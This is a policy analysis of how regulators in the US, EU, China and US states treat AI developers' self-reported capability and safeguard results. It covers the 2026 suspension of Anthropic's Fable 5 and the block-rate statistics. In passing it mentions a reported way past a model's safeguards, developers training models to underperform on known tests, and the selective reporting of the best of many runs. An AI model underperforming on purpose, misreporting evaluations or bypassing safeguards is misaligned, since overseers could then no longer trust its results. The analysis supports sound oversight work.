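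Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* using Meta's Llama 3.1. It lets a tester evaluate a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tasks, which removes one of the usual reasons for refusing a check. The same method could let customers confirm that the model on sale has the hash the tester recorded. With o3, this would have made the difference between the tested and released versions obvious on the first day.

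An attestation would catch invented scores, substituted models and tasks deleted without disclosure. It would not show whether the test measures the right thing or whether the elicitation was good. It also would not rule out earlier runs elsewhere, so a developer could try 27 variants on ordinary machines and obtain an attestation only for the best. Secret tasks help prevent this, because a developer can't rehearse on tasks it has never seen, provided it must also say before the test begins which version it will release.

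Attested tests have a serious weakness, because the developer usually owns the machines. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted the signing keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which a company already has in its own data centre. A regulator could require attested tests to take place in a neutral facility, but the company would then have to move some of its most valuable files there.

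With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show mathematically that a model with a committed hash gave a certain output, without relying on the chip or revealing anything else about the weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a single pass for each of the 1,368 runs in METR's January task set would take about two weeks on one machine, and an agent working for hours makes many thousands of passes with a far larger model. Faster methods and more machines will help, but for now the technique suits short tests or spot checks of a few answers.

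Neither technique could fully verify a figure like Anthropic's automation index. The company could prove that a named version of Claude, given published instructions, had rated a fixed list of tasks and put 26% of them at the required level. But only someone with access to the company's records and staff could check whether the list was a fair sample of its work.

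## The United States release decisions of 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models and cleared them within eighteen days, whereas METR's study of the company took eleven weeks. During the restrictions, Anthropic needed a government licence to give any foreign national access to the models, which makes this the closest thing so far to a licensing decision on a leading AI model. Anthropic published its 99% block rate on the day the restrictions ended, but it is unclear whether officials relied on it.

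### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order cites no test results and doesn't specify what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous.

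The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement only prevents officials from treating that section as authority for mandatory licensing. A later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could restrict a model under export law without contradicting the order's wording. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme through the order alone, because it invoked no statute that would allow one.

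### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant only for selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The US government had also approved the launch, according to a single anonymous person close to the company cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn.

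On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it must get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

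Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something that previously required none. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

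The letter therefore named a risk, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The only publicly known technical evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had reported a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, although the company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Administration officials, however, said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

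Anthropic then tried to reproduce the report's results with other models, and says that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software weaknesses. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic, the applicant, ran this test itself, and the official question is whether the government had made the same comparison before it acted.

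Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask which technical evaluations the decision was based on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what Anthropic would have to show to get the restriction lifted.

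The fullest public answer from an official came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models. His testimony is good evidence that officials claim to have had their own assessment, but it doesn't establish what CAISI had tested by 12 June or what it had found. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to.

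### Partial restoration and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported more than 100 approved institutions. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

The government released the model with fewer safeguards first, probably because it was judging the users more than the model. Limiting access to a list of named companies and agencies restricts who can misuse Mythos 5, even without a classifier. Semafor had earlier reported that officials were concerned the model had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The most important evidence for this step was probably about the partners, and officials published none of it. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s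 Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

The Pentagon and the NSA had not signed off on Fable 5 by 29 June, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). The next day Lutnick withdrew all the controls. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Miller reported. The word "approve" seems to conflict with the White House's position that it doesn't approve releases.

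The approval had conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who reported on the withdrawal letter for Reuters, say that Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. So the decision depended at least partly on promises about future conduct, which block rates cannot measure.

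Anthropic also promised to supply staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. This could make the tests more thorough, since good elicitation takes a lot of staff time and compute. It would also leave the government relying on an applicant's resources to test that applicant's models.

### What the 99% figure shows

Anthropic claimed to block the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases" but did not publish the number of attempts behind that figure. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported it as 99.9%, which would let through a tenth as many attempts as a 99% block rate. Anthropic's own wording is safer to rely on.

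Nobody can tell how precise the figure is without the number of attempts. If Anthropic observed a block rate of 99.5%, it could accurately describe the rate as "over 99%".

| Attempts | Attempts that got through | 95% range for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16% to 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.37% to 0.66% |

Only the largest of these tests would rule out a true failure rate above 1%. The ranges are also valid only if the attempts are independent, and slight rewordings of the same few prompts would not be.

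If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, this falls to about 10%. Anthropic claims a block rate above 99%, so 63% is an upper estimate for its classifier if the measured rate is accurate and the attempts are independent. An attacker who learned from each refusal could do better, while one who kept submitting near-copies of a blocked request would probably do worse.

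The figure also covers only one technique. Anthropic trained the classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it should score well on that behaviour if the training worked. To show that the classifier had learned something more general, Anthropic would need to test it on techniques not used in training. Suppose an attacker tries ten techniques once each, and each has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. If a new classifier cuts the success rate of one technique to 1% but doesn't change the others, that chance falls only to 62%.

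These calculations count attempts that get past the classifier, whether or not they produce harmful results. Anthropic says that in the small share of cases where the model responds, its answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says it has other defences, including monitoring that can detect misuse afterwards. If Anthropic is right about both, 63% greatly overstates the danger from this technique. The company has proposed rating each bypass by the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. A block rate helps assess only the effort, since a technique that needs a hundred tries is harder to use.

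### CAISI's test and the decision

CAISI ran a separate test, but the public knows the result only from one sentence in Anthropic's post. The company wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no block rate from CAISI, no number of attempts and no description of the attacks.

That sentence applies to the old safeguards as well. If CAISI thought those were extraordinarily strong, its verdict alone can't explain why the government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June and cleared it on 30 June. CAISI may have found a large improvement that Anthropic's summary left out, other officials may have wanted a higher standard than CAISI did, or the decision may have depended on Anthropic's commitments. It isn't clear from the published statements which of these is right.

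CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing its results, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. Most developer figures never get a government check. A government body had checked these safeguards, but the public learned of its findings from the applicant.

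No primary source attributes the decision to lift the controls to either the 99% figure or CAISI's test. Lutnick referred to "appropriate safeguards" and "diversion risks", and the passages of his letters that Axios, Semafor and Reuters printed mention neither a percentage nor CAISI. Anthropic says it trained the classifier while working closely with the government, so officials knew about it, but Anthropic doesn't say that they asked for a 99% block rate or treated one as sufficient. Kessler's testimony links CAISI to the department's assessments in general, but he was answering a question about the decision to impose the controls, not lift them. It would therefore be a mistake to cite this case as a precedent for licensing a model at a 99% block rate.

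### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case involved no licence. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to limit a model before its launch. Its source cited security concerns but gave no test result or threshold.

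OpenAI announced the limited preview the next day. It said that it had shown the government the models' capabilities beforehand, spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, and told officials which partners were taking part. The administration cleared a wider release in July. Other developers can read OpenAI's account of its own testing, but there is no published criterion for what they must prove.

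Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This is formally correct, since OpenAI had received a request and could have refused. But Fable 5 had been offline for almost two weeks when the request became public, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could do to a company. Kessler later made this connection himself when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path set out in the June order.

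A request also leaves less of a record than a licence requirement. Lutnick's letter cited legal powers that a court or Congress could examine, but OpenAI had no comparable document to challenge. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default".

### The unpublished August framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace these improvised decisions. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details ahead of a briefing the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials intended to share them only with participating companies. Smaller developers would therefore have to decide whether to join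 before reading the terms.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. Developers who knew which hacking tasks it used could train their models to do badly on them, and the tasks themselves might help attackers. This doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. Officials could publish which kinds of model it covers, who makes the decision, how long a review may take and how a company can contest the result, without revealing the tasks.

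Publishing the threshold is a harder choice, because developers could then aim just below it. But while it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a published hacking score exceeds it. The June order lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered and allows agencies to share assessments with them "as appropriate". This helps developers who ask, but not customers or legislators trying to judge whether the government treats similar models alike.

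The Cato Institute (2026), which wants less government control of AI, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria apply, or who the trusted partners are. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's programme to work better, but made a similar criticism in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which called for decisions to rest on verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

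The framework could also extend beyond hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggested that a government willing to block models for their hacking abilities might also prohibit companies from fully automating AI development. Officials would then need measures of automation, which are much harder to define than a list of hacking tasks.

### Acting quickly on secret evidence

Officials sometimes have to act before they can explain why. Publishing a working method of bypassing a safeguard would let other people use it before the developer had fixed the flaw, and a public hearing might take longer than an attack. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. Because the model ran on company servers, the government could also reverse a mistaken suspension, but it couldn't undo a serious attack.

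The value of speed depends on how long the suspension lasts. Suppose leaving a dangerous bypass open would do as much harm as 500 days of suspension, and suspending the model prevents all of that harm. A one-day suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is dangerous exceeds 1 in 500, or 0.2%. An eighteen-day suspension needs a chance above 3.6%. Weak evidence may therefore justify the first few days, but the government should need better evidence to continue. It should be able to get that evidence, since its staff will have had time to reproduce the reported result and test other models.

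Lutnick's letter had no end date, and neither the letter nor any published rule set out what Anthropic had to prove. The suspension also hurt companies that had been using these models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Dawn reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models may also have slowed fixing the safeguard.

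Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, arguing that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, the same rule would halt almost every new launch, because no developer can make a model that resists every such bypass. The argument suits a company that wants its product back on sale, but the problem is real. If every leading model has some narrow bypass, a rule that treats any bypass as grounds for a recall lets officials choose which companies to stop.

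That much discretion invites suspicion of political motives. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled the company out. In September, the commerce secretary said Anthropic was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). This doesn't show that the June decision was political, and Amazon's report gave officials a technical reason to act. But a government that keeps its evaluation secret will struggle to prove that it would have treated another company the same way.

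Critics also accuse the administration of licensing without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary system of prior approval, and pointed to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The charge seems fair for GPT-5.6, at least as a description of the effect, but it needs some qualification for Fable 5. Lutnick cited a statute in that case, and the dispute is about whether export law extends that far.

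Mayer Brown gives strong reasons for doubt. Users of Fable 5 send requests to a remote server and never receive the model, and the department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside export controls. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now. On the other hand, Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to control access by every foreigner. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, though the export statute leaves courts little room to review such decisions.

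Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on model releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

A statute could preserve most of the speed by letting officials suspend a model at once, provided they gave the developer written reasons within a few days. The suspension would lapse unless an independent evaluator with security clearance had examined the secret evidence. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest step under existing law, with the department identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a control that applies to every developer. The department would then have to choose metrics and define them precisely enough for a company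 to test its model before launch, which is difficult for hacking ability and harder for safeguard strength.

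## What AI laws and bills do with developers' own results

Congress has not yet passed a statute on the release of advanced AI models, but the European Union, China and some US states already have rules that use developers' own figures. A test result can exempt a European developer from some duties, and in China it can determine whether a service launches. California only requires developers to publish their results.

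### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

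A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Because the Act defines the class by comparison with the best models, low benchmark scores are natural evidence for such an argument, and relying on them rewards weak elicitation. The Act guards against this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

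Developers must evaluate models in the class, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time the model launches, although it can get a short extension. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, how much safety margin is left, and what could make that reasoning fail. It also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples show what a test looks like but are too few to check the marking. If a tenth of the answers were marked wrongly, five examples would include at least one error only 41% of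 the time, while 30 would do so 96% of the time.

The code also asks for evaluations by qualified outsiders, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip them if it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This is probably the clearest case in any current regime of a developer's own capability metric exempting a model from an outside check. The exemption gives the developer a strong incentive to report a low score for the new model, and the size of a "negligible" margin matters considerably when a test has only 50 questions.

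The developer can launch without waiting for the AI Office to approve its report, but officials can step in afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can test a model itself if the company's documents leave doubt about its compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the problem is serious enough, it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines for breaking the main duties, refusing access or supplying misleading information can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

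The European system therefore lets developers launch models based on their own test results. Officials can re-run the tests, but this comes too late for models that people have already downloaded.

### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public but not purely internal or research use. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the filing to be accepted before they launch, so it works much like a licence.

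The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets numeric pass marks for the developer's self-assessment.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
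| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model that refuses nearly everything could reach the 95% refusal rate, but it would fail the last test in the table. Anthropic published a 99% block rate for Fable 5 without a matching figure for harmless requests, so on this point the Chinese standard requires more than Anthropic gave the American public.

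The standard measures quite different risks from those that worry US and European legislators. Its list of 31 risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. A model could pass every test in the table and still be very good at hacking. Officials in other countries could use the same format, but they would need different questions.

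The developer also writes the questions. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 general questions, from which the developer draws at least 1,000 at random. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89% of a 2,000-question bank, just below the pass mark. It would still pass about 9% of the time on a single draw of 1,000, and about 60% of the time if the developer made ten draws and reported the best. The developer could improve its chances even more by filling the bank with easy questions.

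The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices have two ways to check a developer's own test results. The developer submits its test questions with the filing, so officials can see whether they were easy, and officials also put their own questions to the model. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed its first attempt for reasons that weren't very clear, and passed on its second after a process that took months. Secret questions are hard to train for, but a company that fails without an explanation has to guess what to fix. American developers would face the same problem if the secret August framework became compulsory.

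### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws don't set pass marks or require approval. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report at or before the launch of a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law took effect in January 2026. It bans false statements, which gives the state some power over what these reports contain.

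A developer's own test results can still restrict the developer indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to comply with it. If a company's framework says it will not release a model that passes a certain test, and the company then reports that its model has passed, releasing that model would break the law. But the company writes the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives developers a reason to write vague thresholds, or to loosen one before a test result blocks a release.

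New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows the same pattern. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF. New York also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and makes large developers keep their ownership details on file with the state.

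Illinois's SB 315 adds compulsory third-party audits. The legislature passed the bill in the spring, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported in June that Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign it. AEI's review of state legislation counts it as law. Illinois doesn't license the auditors, so the value of an audit will depend on whom the developer hires. Virginia has moved more slowly, ordering a study in 2026 of whether to license private verification bodies (IVOs).

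### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a national version of these rules, the Great American AI Act. The director of CAISI would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to examine them every six months. The draft would also ban state laws that specifically regulate model development. The ban and the audit rules would both expire after three years. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

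The draft relied on private audits and would not have given any federal agency a veto over a model's release, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC*. It would have authorized CAISI in law with $100 million a year. In late June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

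The frontier model rules then became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, is dated 23 July and had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets requirements by developer size. All frontier developers must publish their risk assessments and results at or before launch, in a machine-readable format meant to make their claims easier to verify. Large developers must also follow a published framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of their compliance. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, need an IVO. Anthropic's revenue in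 the third quarter of 2026 alone was several times the $5 billion threshold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO has to judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A high capability score can only hurt the applicant under a simple threshold, but under this test a developer could cite a high score in medicine or programming as evidence of benefit. The developer would therefore have a reason to overstate some capabilities and understate others.

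Each organisation that wants an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. Because Congress wouldn't choose the metrics, tests could change faster than legislation. But developers would have some choice over how outsiders measure them, because they choose which IVO to hire. Two very large developers could publish favourable reports based on tests that nobody can compare.

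An IVO would get unredacted records and would have to describe any limits on its access in its report. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have dropped METR's check of its computing power, but METR could have disclosed that without permission. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording first. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. Unlike the state laws' launch reports, these assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally.

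The bill also forbids a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in its launch report. The ban might cover a company that published the best of 27 test runs and did not mention the others. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would give such a company a defence.

A weakness of the July text is that the department could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the rules, and the department could not cover them without new legislation. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate smaller models.

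### Emergency orders

A bad IVO report wouldn't block a model by itself. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or help with a weapon.

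The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before making a formal finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. If the secretary had published methods for assessing such risks, a final order would also need a technical assessment that applied them. A developer's block rate would be one piece of evidence among others, and the government would bear the burden of proof.

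Had this been in force when Fable 5 was suspended in June, the secretary would have had to tell Anthropic what it must do to get the order lifted, which his letter didn't do. He would also have had to send Congress his preliminary reasons within three days. When he lifted the order, he would have had to publish his reasons, with redactions, and these would probably have shown whether officials relied on the 99% block rate.

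However, Anthropic could have challenged a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one. The real suspension lasted eighteen days, well within the 45-day limit, so it could have ended without any court examining the evidence. The bill would still constrain the government more by making these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, might still argue that export law applied.

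It is unclear whether Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same software weaknesses would have succeeded under the bill. The bill's category of weapons help covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", which favours the argument. But its separate exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from another general-purpose AI model. Lawyers would have had to argue over whether GPT-5.5's ability to find a flaw makes that ability public.

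The bill made little progress over the summer. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

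### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar considered giving the government a broader power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text, and who would run the tests was still in dispute.

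According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. A developer would presumably answer with its own capability and safeguard metrics. If the law didn't specify who could check those metrics, the secretary might have to accept the company's account or do without one. Senator Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on verification and testing.

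A coalition that included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked senators to go further. It wanted the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards, and it wanted mandatory independent audits. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

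On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The two bills differ most in what happens while the evidence is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's proposal would keep the model on sale until the government had persuaded a judge. If that took two weeks, both customers and anyone using the model for an attack would keep access during that time. A developer could also more easily bring the court a favourable report from a firm with little expertise, because evaluators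 would be unlicensed. However, the proposal would have forced officials to explain the June suspension to a judge before it began. Anthropic said it would revise the bill's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

### The December bills

By early December, Congress had stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

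Of these US proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model (announcement carried by Targeted News Service, 3 December). Independent verification organisations would do the testing. A developer's own results would presumably still form much of the application, but only under this bill would weak evidence alone keep a model off the market.

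Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which would still rely on IVOs and set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original, hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, so officials would depend much less on developers' own results. The models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require a company to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

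That power would give internal automation metrics a legal role they don't have now. An official enforcing a limit on growth would need to measure how fast a company was improving its models, but METR's estimates for Anthropic were too uncertain to show even whether the company had doubled its earlier rate.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

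| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer's own figure can do | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement since August | Help exempt a model from extra duties or outside evaluation | Outside evaluators under the code; the Commission |
| China's filing rules | In force | Support or block a filing | The internet regulator, using its own questions |
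| California SB 53 | In force | Inform the public; show a breach of the developer's own framework | No compulsory outside check |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No compulsory outside check |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature; AEI counts it as law | Much the same as in California | Unlicensed third-party auditors |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Inform an audit, with no power to block | Licensed IVOs |
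| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced; since revised by Trahan | Inform an assessment or an emergency order | Auditors, and IVOs for the largest developers |
| Senate draft | Unpublished; talks stalled in September | Possibly serve as proof of reasonable steps | Undecided |
| Anthropic's bill | Leaked draft | Serve as evidence in court | Unlicensed evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Support an application for approval | IVOs |
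| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Supplement the government's own tests | Government evaluators inside companies |

### Metrics and assessors that do not exist yet

Many of these bills depend on measurements that nobody knows how to make well. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks, but there is no accepted method for estimating either. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were below 2%. If competent assessors' estimates of that chance ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the test wouldn't settle whether to allow the model.

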